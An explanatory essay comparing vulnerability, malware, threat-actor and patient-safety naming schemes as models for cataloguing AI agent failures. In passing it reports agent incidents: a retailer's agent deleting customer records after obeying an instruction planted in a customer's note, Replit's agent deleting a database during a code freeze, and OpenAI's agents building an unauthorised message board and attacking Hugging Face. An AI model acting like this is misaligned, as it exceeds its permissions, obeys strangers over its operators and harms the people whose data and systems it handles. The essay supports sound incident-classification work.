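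A number alone is still enough to link two reports, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of 100,000 flaws to repair first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams look at evidence of actual attacks and at their own exposure. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and that share has stayed steady.

### One contract in Washington

Mann and Christey expected that a common list might need "a single neutral authority" to settle conflicts between commercial interests. MITRE has filled that role with money from the US government, but its contract nearly lapsed in April 2025. MITRE said that it would add no new CVEs after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA, the government agency responsible, extended the contract for 11 months just hours before it was due to expire,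 as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later denied that funds had been short and called the problem "a contract administration issue", though the cause probably mattered little to the people who depend on the list.

Alternatives to CVE appeared immediately. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes two of them, a non-profit meant to take over MITRE's work and a decentralised numbering scheme from Luxembourg called GCVE. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own scheme. If several of these became popular, vendors would have to match their records to each list, or somebody would have to match the lists to one another. The matching problem of 1999 would then return at the level of numbering schemes.

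The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and the CVE board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of that board. Neutrality between governments has also evidently been harder to arrange than neutrality between companies. Some Europeans are uneasy about sending technical data to a programme funded by the US government, and there has reportedly been talk of amending an EU law to refer to European identifiers instead of CVE.

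### The same idea for viruses

In 2002, people often asked MITRE whether CVE would also give standard names to viruses. Anti-virus companies had as many names for a virus as security companies had once had for phf. In the spring of 2004, at least three variants of the Netsky virus appeared within a couple of days, along with new variants of Mydoom, Bagle and Beagle. Network administrators couldn't tell from the names whether they faced one outbreak or several, or whether their software protected them.

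MITRE responded with Common Malware Enumeration, or CME (malware is software written to do harm, such as viruses and worms). Kuo and Beck (2005), in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*, explain that it was modeled on CVE. Each company would keep its own name for a threat and add a neutral number to it. If one product reported "NewOutbreak.A!M-555" and another "OldFamily.CC!M-555", the user could tell from "M-555" that these were the same threat. Using the numbers was voluntary, as with CVE, and the board included most of the big anti-virus companies.

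Only serious outbreaks qualified for a number. According to MITRE's *About CME*, at least one participant had to judge the threat so significant that every anti-virus company should offer an immediate defence. That participant then sent a sample to a central server, which automatically issued a number and passed the sample to the other companies. The server then stopped issuing numbers automatically for two hours, so that two companies reporting the same outbreak wouldn't receive different ones. Any further request had to wait until the participants agreed whether the threat was new.

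CME started limited operations in early 2005 and went public that October, with 23 numbers already assigned. Virus researchers at a conference in Dublin were hostile to the plan, according to eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005). Audience members pointed out that anti-virus programs recognise threats in different ways, so one attack might get two numbers or two attacks might share one, and Kuo conceded the point. Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at an anti-virus company, called the plan "impossible to achieve". He said that 73% of vulnerabilities had no CVE number when he last looked, and that there were far more viruses than vulnerabilities.

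Seltzer (2008) reports in *CME RIP* that by May 2008 the list had 39 entries, the newest from January 2007. So CME assigned only 16 more numbers in the 15 months after its launch, and then stopped.

### Why the numbers stopped

Seltzer attributes the failure mainly to timing. People who find a vulnerability can often choose when to announce it and get a number first, but virus writers give no notice. The confusion over names is worst in the first hours or the first day or two, when a common number would help most. But nobody could know in those hours whether the outbreak was big enough to qualify, or which companies' names referred to the same virus. By the time a useful entry existed, the crisis was usually over.

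Kuo and Beck expected the technical obstacles to common naming to disappear within about 48 hours, and a late number could still have helped people who study old outbreaks. But demand for old virus numbers was apparently small, whereas old vulnerability numbers remain in daily use. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock's chart of current attacks included CVE-2017-9841, a flaw whose number was nine years old. A vulnerability can stay dangerous as long as some systems remain unrepaired, so a number that arrives a few days late can still be useful for years.

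The second explanation is volume. Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at the anti-virus company Kaspersky, told Seltzer in 2008 that Kaspersky was receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day. Even 10,000 a day would come to 3.65 million a year, about 36 times CVE's record total for 2026. But CME never tried to number every sample, so volume can't be the full explanation. Seltzer also noticed that after early 2007, attackers seemed to replace a few huge outbreaks with hundreds or thousands of small ones. That left CME with very few huge outbreaks to number, and numbering the small ones would have overwhelmed the invited experts who had to agree on each case. CVE has survived enormous growth by letting others issue its numbers, but this was a poor option for CME because no company was the natural owner of a virus.

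Schouwenberg also blamed the press. Journalists called one worm "KamaSutra", after a message it could send, and hardly anyone used its number, CME-24. Seltzer admitted that he would have put "KamaSutra" in a headline too. Press coverage is the weakest of the three explanations, because vulnerabilities get vivid names too. The name EchoLeak didn't make CVE-2025-32711 less useful, since software and security staff use the number whatever the newspapers print. The press mattered more to CME only because one of CME's main aims was to reduce public confusion.

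Kuo had long held that the naming mess was "not a technical problem" and that anti-virus companies simply had to be willing to fix it. Seltzer suspected that nobody had needed CME in the first place. Both views are hard to test with a single failure. But CVE was run by the same organisation, had much the same design, and also depended on voluntary cooperation between competitors. Goodwill would have to have been considerably scarcer among anti-virus companies to explain why CME failed and CVE didn't. Timing and the difficulty of saying where one virus ends and the next begins seem to be better explanations.

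### Bears, typhoons and castles

Companies that track hacker groups have the same naming problem. The Russian-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Cozy Bear is Midnight Blizzard to Microsoft, APT29 to Mandiant (now part of Google) and Cloaked Ursa to Palo Alto Networks. Reuters found a hacker network that had 48 nicknames in 2016, according to TechRepublic's *Will Massive Security Glossary From Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Improve Collaboration?*.

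In June 2025, CrowdStrike and Microsoft published a crosswalk of their names. Their analysts had compared what they knew and matched more than 80 groups. CrowdStrike called the result a "Rosetta Stone" and said that a single naming standard was "not practical and may not be possible". Microsoft also ruled out a single standard, and announced that Google and Palo Alto Networks would contribute. By Mann and Christey's arithmetic, a direct crosswalk takes the least work for two companies, but four companies would need six crosswalks to cover every pair, compared with four mappings to a common list.

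Jen Easterly and Ciaran Martin, who used to run the American and British cybersecurity agencies (TechRadar, *Are we making hackers sound too cool?*), welcomed the crosswalk but thought it didn't go far enough. In Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*, they argued that the names serve marketing more than defence. They pointed out that Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound closely related, although the first spies on telephone companies and the second prepares to disrupt American infrastructure. They wanted one public, vendor-neutral system, and cited NATO's names for aircraft and the international codes for diseases as proof that this was possible.

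The comparison with aircraft is not very convincing, because two observers can usually agree that they have seen the same model. With hackers, each company sees the part of a group's activity that touches its own customers. Sophos explains in its *Threat Intelligence Executive Report Volume 2025 Number 4* (2025) that names differ partly for this reason, and that matching them is simple only when two companies have seen the same activity. Many matches are therefore likely to be partial overlaps. If Microsoft's group overlaps with CrowdStrike's, and CrowdStrike's with Google's, Microsoft and Google may still be tracking different people. Giving such a group a number wouldn't settle who belongs to it.

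Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* questions whether the names given to attacker groups matter much. Most security teams rarely act on them, because they need to know an attacker's methods and whether their own systems are exposed. Forrester still recommends that a neutral body maintain a single identifier for each group, since security companies have brands to promote.

A year after the crosswalk, the number of vocabularies had not obviously fallen. In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced two older schemes inside Google with a new one. TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* explains that the second word of each name now gives the country or motive, such as CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia and COMET for criminals with no visible tie to a country. The new scheme is tidier for Google's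 customers, but everyone else has another convention to translate. Each name also includes a conclusion about the group that may prove wrong. If a COMET group turns out to work for Russia, Google will have to rename it or keep an inaccurate name.

### When neutral numbering works

| | Vulnerabilities (CVE) | Malware (CME) | Attackers (2025 crosswalk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one item | A flaw in particular software, under written rules | An outbreak, with all its files | A group of people whom each company sees in part |
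| Who can settle a doubt | Often the software's maker | Nobody in particular | Sometimes a government |
| When the common label arrives | Often before the announcement | After experts have judged the outbreak serious | After companies have coined their own names |
| How long people need it | Often years | Mostly days | As long as the group is active |
| Who issues it | Many organisations | One central server | Nobody, since there is no common number |

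CVE and CME shared MITRE's reputation, voluntary use and a modest design, so none of these can be enough to make a numbering scheme succeed. The differences in the table are more likely to explain why CVE succeeded and CME failed, although two or three cases are too few to establish which difference matters most.

The first requirement for numbering is probably that people agree on what counts as one item. For an AI agent, this is easiest with a single event or a flaw in a single product. The retailer's deletion happened on a particular day in a particular database, and EchoLeak was a flaw in a service that Microsoft controlled and could repair. A general problem such as "agents obey text planted by strangers" has no such boundary or owner. If two shops reported it, nobody could say whether they had found one item or two, so a category would be more useful than a number.

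The number also has to be assigned early, unless the item matters for long enough that a late number is still useful. An early number must not depend on an explanation, because early explanations are often wrong. Hugging Face at first described an outside adversary, and five days later the agents turned out to be OpenAI's. A name in the style of Google's would have needed replacing within the week, while a plain incident number could have stayed the same.

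A numbering system needs a trustworthy issuer with continuing funding, and as the volume grows, others must be able to issue numbers too. Companies that run agents could number their own incidents, much as Microsoft numbers flaws in its own products. They would need rules for when to split or merge incidents, and CVE's experience suggests allowing a year or more to get those rules right.

Even a well-run scheme can only number what someone has already recognised as a single problem. At OpenAI, the port sweep in June and the failed server in July both came from agents using an improvised message board. Staff who didn't know this would have given the two incidents separate numbers.

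## What did CWE and ATT&CK add, and are their codes applied alike?

CVE numbers don't show which flaws came from the same programming mistake. A company that wants to train its programmers, or buy a tool that catches the most common mistakes, needs somebody to sort the flaws by type of mistake first.

MITRE tried this on its own list in 2006. *Vulnerability Type Distribution in CVE* (2006), a mailing list post, reported that buffer overflows had been the most common type for years until flaws in web applications overtook them in 2005. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run code in other visitors' browsers, was now the most common type on the whole list. Buffer overflows ranked fourth among the new entries for 2006. A company still training its web programmers mainly to avoid buffer overflows could have learned of this change from the sorted entries, but not from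 unsorted numbers.

### How CWE grew out of CVE

MITRE had been sorting CVE entries into rough groups since 1999. According to MITRE's *History* of CWE, these groups were good enough for running the list but too rough for companies that have to tell customers exactly which mistakes their code-scanning tools can find. In 2005, MITRE therefore grouped more than 1,500 real flaws, each with its CVE number, into 290 types. It combined these with several other classifications and released the first version of CWE in 2006.

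The people who built CWE worked directly from numbered CVE entries and took about seven years, compared with 80 in Mann and Christey's example from chemistry. CWE is therefore better support than the chemistry example for their 1999 argument that a plain list should come before a classification.

CWE now has more than 900 entries on four levels. The example in each row below is a narrower case of the one above it:

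| Level | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664 | Mishandling a resource, such as memory or a file, at any point in its use |
| Class | CWE-119 | Reading or writing outside a block of memory |
| Base | CWE-125 | Reading outside the block |
| Variant | CWE-126 | Reading past the end of the block |

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) recommends base and variant entries for coding vulnerabilities, because a programmer can act on them. Class entries are acceptable if nothing narrower fits, and pillars are rarely useful. MITRE also marks each entry on a scale from "Allowed" to "Prohibited" for this purpose. The code on Microsoft's record of EchoLeak, CWE-74, is a class, which is why it was so broad. (CWE does have a narrower entry for AI prompts.)

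The choice of level can change a count considerably. In the 2025 data, 219 flaws had the code CWE-269, for mismanaged privileges. If MITRE had also counted the flaws filed under the narrower entries below CWE-269, the total would have been 633. An analyst who searched for CWE-269 alone would miss about two-thirds of them. One of the narrower entries is CWE-250, for software that runs with more privileges than it needs, which is close to what the furniture retailer's security team wrote on its ticket.

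At first, CWE had only one hierarchy. MITRE later added several "views", which select and arrange the same entries for different audiences. This is a sensible compromise, because each profession can group the entries its own way without changing the codes. But CWE is still not simple to use. Jericho (2025) complains in *Has CWE Jumped the Shark?* that the full list fills a 2,812-page PDF and is more useful to academics and developers than to people doing everyday security work such as patching.

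### One flaw, from number to category

CVE-2022-1160 is a flaw in the text editor Vim. Its description uses the term "heap buffer overflow", which means that the program accessed memory outside a block it had reserved while running. The description leaves out whether Vim read or wrote there. A stray write can corrupt other data and may let an attacker take over the program, while a stray read is more likely to leak data or cause a crash.

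NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels the flaw CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. After checking the technical evidence, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* that the code should be CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read. A diagnostic tool's output shows Vim reading one byte too far, and the repair adds a missing end marker so that Vim stops reading in time. The variant CWE-126 would also fit, so even a careful check leaves more than one possible code.

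The vague description probably contributed to the mistake. The simplified view of 130 entries that NVD analysts use may have contributed too. It has no entry for heap overflows, and the nearest broader entry is CWE-787, which covers out-of-bounds writes.

### How often are the CWE codes right?

Nong and colleagues audited the codes of 15,556 flaws in open-source software from 2017 to 2026. They used language models to describe each CWE entry and each flaw in the same eight fields, such as root cause, trigger and impact, and then to find the entry that best matched each flaw. The models could read the repaired code as well as the description. The team did not train a model on existing NVD codes, because it would have learned the mistakes in them. When the chosen entry differed from the NVD code, another model judged whether the NVD code was wrong or a different reasonable choice.

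| Result | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| The audit tool and the NVD had the same code | 49.70% |
| The codes differed, but the NVD's was defensible | 31.37% |
| The NVD's code was right and the tool was wrong | 15.30% |
| The NVD's code contradicted the evidence | 3.63% |

The NVD's code was right or defensible in the first three rows, which make up 96% of the sample. Two of the researchers reviewed the 564 flaws in the last row by hand and confirmed 434 mistakes, or 2.8% of the sample. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the judging model missed about one in six known mistakes in a test.

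For someone looking for repeated failures, the 31% is a bigger problem than the 3%. Two analysts can have good reasons for coding the same kind of flaw differently, and checking for errors would not fix this.

Among the confirmed mistakes, the most common type (23%) was coding the consequence instead of the cause. CVE-2026-26014 concerns encryption software that could use the same one-time value twice with the same key, which lets an attacker work out secret material and forge messages. NVD coded it as exposure of sensitive information, which is a result of the reuse. Somebody studying reused one-time values would miss the record, and a programmer who saw only the code wouldn't know what to repair. The retailer's compliance team similarly recorded the erased data but not the planted instruction.

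A simple table of corrections wouldn't help much, because the 434 mistakes involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right codes, and four in five of the wrong codes came from a different family of weaknesses than the right ones. Nong and colleagues also report that contradicted codes have become more common, but this trend is weak. The share of contradicted codes was highest in 2019, at 6.1%, and was 3.1% in 2026.

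The organisation that issued the CVE number was the best predictor of a code's precision. Among the 15 organisations with the most flaws in the sample, exact matches ranged from 39% for Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence. Part of this gap may come from the kinds of flaws each organisation handles. Wordfence specialises in WordPress websites, and cross-site scripting, a typical website flaw, has one of the easiest codes to get right (89% exact matches across the sample).

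Organisations that publish vulnerability records now assign more of the CWE codes themselves. In the data for MITRE's 2025 ranking of weaknesses, 67% of records had a code from the publishing organisation, up from 53% a year earlier. NIST's decision in April 2026 to enrich fewer records will probably raise that share further. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) argues that these organisations are best placed to choose a code because they are closest to the product. However, when MITRE asked 281 of them to review 9,468 records whose existing codes looked too broad or didn't match certain keywords, it received answers for only 26% of the records.

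The disagreement over EchoLeak's severity was not unusual. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, found that organisations gave different severity ratings to flaws with identical descriptions and CWE codes.

### CWE codes for an AI agent

The audit by Nong and colleagues included 102 flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can read files, run commands and remember earlier sessions. The tool and the NVD had the same code for 44% of them, a little below the average, and only one code contradicted the evidence. So when a flaw in an agent's software has a CVE number and a published repair, people seem to code it about as well as any other flaw.

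An everyday report can fit more than one CWE code. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) applied CWE to 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues on GitHub, where OpenClaw's developers track problems. The reports received 521 codes of 59 types, or about 1.5 codes each. One Reddit post received five codes. It described a risky set-up, with passwords in local files and a browser tool that could visit untrusted sites.

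Pairs of coders made exactly the same decision on 95 to 97% of the items. But those decisions included whether an item belonged in the study, so the figures don't show how often two people would pick the same CWE code. The researchers also deliberately used broader codes for Reddit posts than for GitHub issues. Reddit posts tend to have few technical details, so this was reasonable, but it means a user and a developer could report the same failure and get different codes.

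Akhond and colleagues found that CWE was not enough by itself, so they added a second layer for interactions between an agent's parts, such as when outside text influences the model and the model then calls a tool. At the retailer, CWE could describe the excessive permissions on the engineer's account, but describing how a customer's note led to a delete command would need something like this second layer.

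### Tactics and techniques

CWE describes flaws in products, while ATT&CK describes what attackers do. MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for an experiment in which some staff imitated known intruders on MITRE's own network and others tried to detect them. It published ATT&CK in 2015. A "tactic" is the attacker's aim, and a "technique" is a method of achieving it. For example, an intruder who deletes a computer's activity logs is using the technique Indicator Removal for the tactic Defense Evasion. One technique can serve several tactics. The 2022 version for company networks had 14 tactics and 191 techniques, many with narrower sub-techniques. MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

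Defenders had a practical reason to adopt these labels, which make alerts easier to understand. Their detection products run hundreds of rules, each of which raises an alert when it finds a particular suspicious action. An alert that somebody has run "wevtutil.exe" with the option "cl" means little to a new analyst, but the label "Indicator Removal" shows why it might matter. CISA recommends using the same labels in security warnings, so an analyst can connect an alert on one computer with a published account of an attack elsewhere.

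ATT&CK is a finite list, so people soon also used it to measure security products by counting the techniques for which a product had at least one rule. They called this count "coverage". *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Virkud and colleagues also found at least 19 security vendors using it in their advertising.

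### Four rule sets in October 2022

To see whether coverage meant much, Virkud and colleagues took a snapshot of the rules in three commercial products and in Sigma, a collection with hundreds of volunteer contributors.

| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
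| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% | Not comparable |

The last column leaves out rules that the vendors rated low or medium risk. Analysts usually have more alerts than they can investigate, so they are less likely to look at alerts from these rules. Carbon Black rates only severity, meaning the damage an attack could do, and its high-severity rules covered 46% of techniques. Elastic's equivalent figure was 26%, but each vendor rates its own rules, so the gap may only mean that Carbon Black gives higher ratings. Sigma's coverage also fell when the researchers removed its less critical rules.

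Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the commercial products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why. Twenty-one could not be detected effectively, often because any rule would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted systems other than the computers these products monitor, and eight took place on other companies' platforms. For example, software on a company's own computers cannot detect an attacker studying the company's staff on social media. A product would therefore need many ineffective rules to reach 100% coverage.

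The researchers also compared the labels that the commercial products gave to the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware, a hacker group or a CVE number, that at least two products mentioned in their rules. For 19 of the 37, no two products had a technique in common. The rules for the hacker group FIN7, for example, used 14 different techniques, and no two products shared any. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37, they agreed on 12.5% of the labels.

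These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. One vendor may have written a rule for a hacker group's malware while another wrote one for how the group steals passwords, and those rules should have different labels. A fairer test is to compare rules that detect the same action.

### One action, two correct labels

Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, an ordinary program that looks up internet addresses. The rules were almost identical, except that Splunk's covered one more option. Elastic labelled its rule Application Layer Protocol, under the tactic Command and Control, which covers sending orders to a computer the attacker has taken over. Splunk labelled its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under the tactic Exfiltration, which covers stealing data.

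Both labels are reasonable. Attackers can hide messages in address lookups, putting stolen data in the queries or commands in the replies. The rule detects only that somebody ran the program in an unusual way, so its author has to guess the purpose. But an analyst using Elastic might start by looking for an intruder controlling the machine, while one using Splunk might start by checking which files were sent out.

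Overlapping definitions cause the same trouble. CVE-2021-4034 is a flaw in pkexec, a Linux program that decides whether a user may do something as administrator. An ordinary user can exploit it to gain full control. Carbon Black filed its rule for this flaw under Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Elastic and Splunk used Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. Both labels fit, because pkexec is a mechanism for granting higher rights and the attack exploits a bug in it. The researchers could match these rules only because all three vendors had included the CVE number.

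When Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that such variety in labels might be a good thing. This is a fair point if a label only has to help an experienced analyst think about an alert. It is much less convincing if people want to use labels to search for earlier cases, because a search for "Exfiltration" would find the nslookup alerts in one product and miss them in the other.

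### Why coverage makes a poor score

A technique counts as covered if a product has at least one rule for it. But attackers can usually carry out a technique in many ways, and a rule may catch only one of them. A single rule can also count toward several techniques. One of Splunk's rules was labeled with six, because the activity it detects can be part of several kinds of attack. A product with only that rule would cover 3% of ATT&CK.

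A vendor can therefore raise its score by relabelling its rules, without detecting anything new. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since several labels are often defensible. Two products with the same score may also have rules for different techniques, or use the same label for quite different detections.

MITRE warns people not to treat ATT&CK as a bingo card. But staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that their customers often chose products by advertised coverage, and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". A company that runs AI agents could make the same mistake with any list of agent failures, by counting the categories for which it has some safeguard.

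### What later studies add

The snapshot is four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between commercial products. More recent studies mostly ask whether people who read the same report of an attack choose the same ATT&CK labels. They often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

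If two people agree on 85% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Several groups of coders have reached agreement scores near 0.7. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa above 0.70 for coders with training and written guidelines. *CTI-HAL* (2025) gives 0.70 on a similar measure for reports about one hacker group. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reached 0.67, although they only had to judge whether an existing label was right, which should be easier than choosing one from hundreds.

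Reaching that level can take a lot of work. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) started with 1,965 sentences from attack reports, and 981 of them needed another review because agreement was too low. These results aren't directly comparable with the 12.5% for vendors, which isn't corrected for chance and includes rules for different actions. But they suggest that people can apply ATT&CK fairly consistently if they share instructions and settle their disagreements, which competing vendors have little occasion to do.

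Broad categories are somewhat more reliable than narrow ones. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tested software that assigns the labels and found that a third of its errors came from confusing techniques with similar meanings. In about 79% of those cases, the two techniques belonged to the same tactic. People can also disagree about the tactic, as the nslookup rules show.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined 3,110 Sigma rules in the spring of 2026 and found that a quarter of the techniques they covered had only one rule each. About 11% of the rules named a tactic but no technique, so they would add nothing to a count of techniques even if they worked perfectly. Four weeks after that snapshot, Sigma's maintainers relabelled their rules because a new version of ATT&CK had renamed Defense Evasion as "Stealth" and moved part of it into a new tactic, "Defense Impairment". An analyst comparing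 alerts from before and after the change now has to map one version of ATT&CK to the other.

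## What happened when medicine gave its errors common names?

CWE and ATT&CK are mostly tools for security staff, so they have seldom had to serve several professions at once, as common names for medical errors must. If a child in hospital gets ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse, a pharmacist, a software engineer and a lawyer may all write about it, but they won't all focus on the same part of the event.

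*Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) describes how muddled the vocabulary had become. One survey had found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event", and another review had found 24 definitions of "error". "Near miss" and "close call" were two names for similar things, while writers used the single term "medical error" for honest mistakes, deliberate breaches of the rules and failures of whole systems.

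Disease names once had the same problem. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, a companion paper by Sherman, Castro and colleagues with the same main title, quotes the nineteenth-century statistician William Farr, who complained that many diseases had three or four names and that each name was used for three or four diseases. The International Classification of Diseases, now used worldwide, began with Farr's campaign for a uniform list. People who studied medical errors hoped for a similar classification.

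### Forty-eight agreed concepts

In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) started work on an international classification for patient safety. Its drafting group included specialists in medicine, law, health data, classification and patient advocacy. They exchanged drafts by email, held five meetings and surveyed more than 250 experts in two rounds. The group settled on 46 concepts, and the outside experts it invited to challenge the list added two more.

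The group believed that the problem lay more in the concepts than in the words, so it defined each concept before choosing a "preferred term" for it. For example, "error" is the preferred term for failing to carry out a plan as intended, or for carrying out the wrong plan. Other terms could stay in use to suit different languages, regions and clinical disciplines. A hospital could keep saying "close call", provided it knew that this meant WHO's "near miss". People would have to change much less than if everyone had to use the same terms, and the approach works rather like a crosswalk between vocabularies.

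Four of the terms describe how far an event got. All but the first of the examples from Runciman and colleagues concern a blood transfusion:

| WHO term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable circumstance | Significant potential for harm, but no incident | A busy intensive care unit is badly understaffed for a whole shift |
| Near miss | An incident that did not reach the patient | Someone connects blood to the wrong patient's line, but a colleague notices before it flows |
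| No harm incident | An incident that reached the patient without discernible harm | The wrong blood flows, but happens to be compatible |
| Harmful incident, or adverse event | An incident that harmed the patient | The wrong blood flows, and the patient dies of the reaction |

These distinctions depend on there being a patient, whom everyone in the hospital can identify, and staff can usually say whether the blood reached that person. An AI agent's mistakes have no fixed equivalent. If the furniture retailer's agent had deleted the 4,100 customer records and a backup had restored them before any customer logged in, the product team might call that a near miss, while the compliance team might call it a loss of personal data.

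The WHO also distinguishes an error, which is unintended, from a "violation", which is a deliberate departure from a procedure or rule. This distinction is even harder to apply to agents. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze, and classifying that as an error or a violation would require deciding what the agent intended, for which there is no agreed test. The US agencies' definition of a "control incident" avoids this problem because it depends only on whether anyone had instructed the agent to act as it did.

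### One incident, several types

The 48 concepts belong to a larger framework of ten classes and about 600 concepts. One class is the type of incident, and the others include contributing factors, the outcome for the patient, how staff discovered the problem and what they did to limit the damage. The framework has 13 incident types, including medication, medical equipment, documentation and patient accidents.

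An incident can have more than one type. Suppose someone sets up an infusion pump wrongly, and it delivers an overdose of a sedative that stops the patient's breathing. Runciman and colleagues would file this under both "medication" and "equipment", so a pharmacist looking for overdoses and an engineer looking for pump problems would both find it.

The retailer could likewise file its deletion under both "excessive rights" and "followed embedded instruction", and neither team would have to persuade the other that its label was the right one. I think allowing several labels is the most useful idea in the WHO scheme for anyone recording agent failures, but it makes counting harder. In England, where staff can also tick several answers, NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) warns that adding up the categories would count some incidents more than once. An archive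 can avoid this by giving each incident a unique ID and counting the IDs.

The boundary between classes isn't always firm either. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that one incident can be a contributing factor to another. For instance, OpenAI's agents set up a message board without permission, which was a problem in itself and also helped them attack Hugging Face.

### A narrow scheme against a general one

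Medical error taxonomies already existed when WHO began its work. *A review of medical error taxonomies*, by Taib, McIntosh and colleagues, compared 26 of them and found little evidence that anyone had done so systematically before. Two American schemes took opposite approaches.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published its Patient Safety Event Taxonomy in 2005. The taxonomy is meant for all kinds of events and has five main headings: the impact on the patient, the type of process that failed, the setting and people involved, the cause, and the measures that might prevent a repeat. According to *NQF endorses Patient Safety Event Taxonomy*, a trade article from that year, "type" includes communication, patient management and clinical performance.

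The other scheme, from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), covers only medication errors. Yao's *Data Quality Assessment of Narrative Medication Error Reports* calls it the first taxonomy designed exclusively for them. It lists error types, such as "wrong drug" and "wrong rate". A separate index, explained in NCC MERP's *Two Decades*, grades each error by whether it reached the patient and how much harm it did.

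*Comparing the usability and reliability* (Taib, McIntosh and colleagues, 2012) tested the two schemes with 20 nurses and 21 pharmacists. The participants rated them about equally usable, but most preferred the NCC MERP scheme. It was also more reliable for classifying medication errors. The difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

A narrow scheme may be easier to apply because it requires less interpretation and can use words its readers already know from their work. A pharmacist can check for a "wrong drug" error by comparing the prescription with the label on the bottle. Under the general scheme, if a nurse mishears a dose over the telephone, one person might reasonably call it a failure of communication and another a failure of clinical performance.

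But the comparison used the kind of error that the narrow scheme was designed to classify, and that scheme cannot classify a fall or an infection. The two schemes also differ in more than breadth, so the result doesn't prove that breadth was the cause. The reliability of the NCC MERP scheme differed significantly between the nurses and the pharmacists. Compliance officers might therefore apply a set of codes for agent failures less consistently than security engineers do, and it would be worth testing the codes with both groups before recommending them to either.

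The NCC MERP index has also had difficulties. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, 101 users of a medication-error database each graded 27 invented or simplified cases with the index.

 

The researchers merged the nine categories into six before analysing the answers, partly because some could be read as substantially similar. Merging can only raise the raw rate of agreement, since two people who chose different categories may now count as agreeing, but it also makes the categories less informative.

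Use of the narrow scheme has nonetheless become routine. *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports* states that either the person who files the report or the analyst who reviews it sorts nearly every medication-related report into the scheme's error types.

A narrow scheme for classifying agent failures might cover only coding tools that damage data. Engineers could probably apply it quite consistently. But a planted instruction can make one agent delete records and another forward a mailbox, and the scheme would include only the deletion.

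### Safety reports and help-desk tickets

A study at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, is the closest parallel to the retailer's four tickets. Staff there could report trouble with the patient-records software in two ways. They could file a confidential safety report without fear of punishment, or ask the IT help desk for support, which created a ticket. *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events* describes an attempt to find one set of categories for both.

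The researchers looked only at events that involved medicines and patients under 18. They also had to decide which tickets described a safety event. A request to add a new medicine to the software's library did not count. Another ticket did count because a pharmacy technician had to override a safety check after scanning a medicine that the pharmacy stocked but whose code was missing from the library. The help desk would have done much the same work for both tickets.

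One reviewer first tried four sets of categories on 80 safety reports and 140 tickets from the second half of 2018:

| Set of categories | Safety reports it could classify | Help-desk tickets it could classify |
|---|---|---|
| Safety domains for health software | 86% | 99% |
| Sociotechnical model (people, workflow, hardware and so on) | 86% | 100% |
| Magrabi classification | 61% | 99% |
| Five published safety concerns, merged with the clinic's own list | 36% | 100% |

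The clinic's safety committee chose the last set, although it could classify the fewest reports. The first set could classify nearly all of them, but 92% of the tickets fell under a single principle, "complete/correct use" of the software, which didn't help anyone work out what to repair. The committee wanted categories that explained why an event had happened. It also wanted a manageable number of categories, which counted against the Magrabi classification, even though an international standard includes it.

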